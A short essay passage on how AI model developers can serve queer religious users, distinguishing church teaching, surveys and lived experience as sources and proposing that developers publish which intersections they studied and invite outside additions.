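Much of the difficulty comes from using one source to answer several questions. Bishops are the right people to ask what the Catholic Church teaches. A survey of Catholics is the right way to find out what Catholics think, if it reports how much they disagree. Neither is a good source on how a woman can bring her girlfriend to a church wedding. For that, a developer should ask women who have done it or decided against it. An assistant can use all three sources in one reply if it makes clear which is which.

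The developer still has to decide which situations deserve this effort. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* suggests looking, among the people a system affects indirectly, for those with little say in its design and those it is most likely to harm, though it gives no formula for ranking them. By those standards, queer religious people asking about their families rank well above most other intersections.

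Whatever the developer chooses, it should publish the list of intersections it examined, its reasons for choosing them, and the number of people it heard from in each. It should also let outsiders propose additions, since the people missing from the list are the ones its designers didn't think of. Organisations as well as individuals could make proposals, so that nobody has to identify herself as queer and Catholic to report that the assistant gives queer Catholics bad advice.
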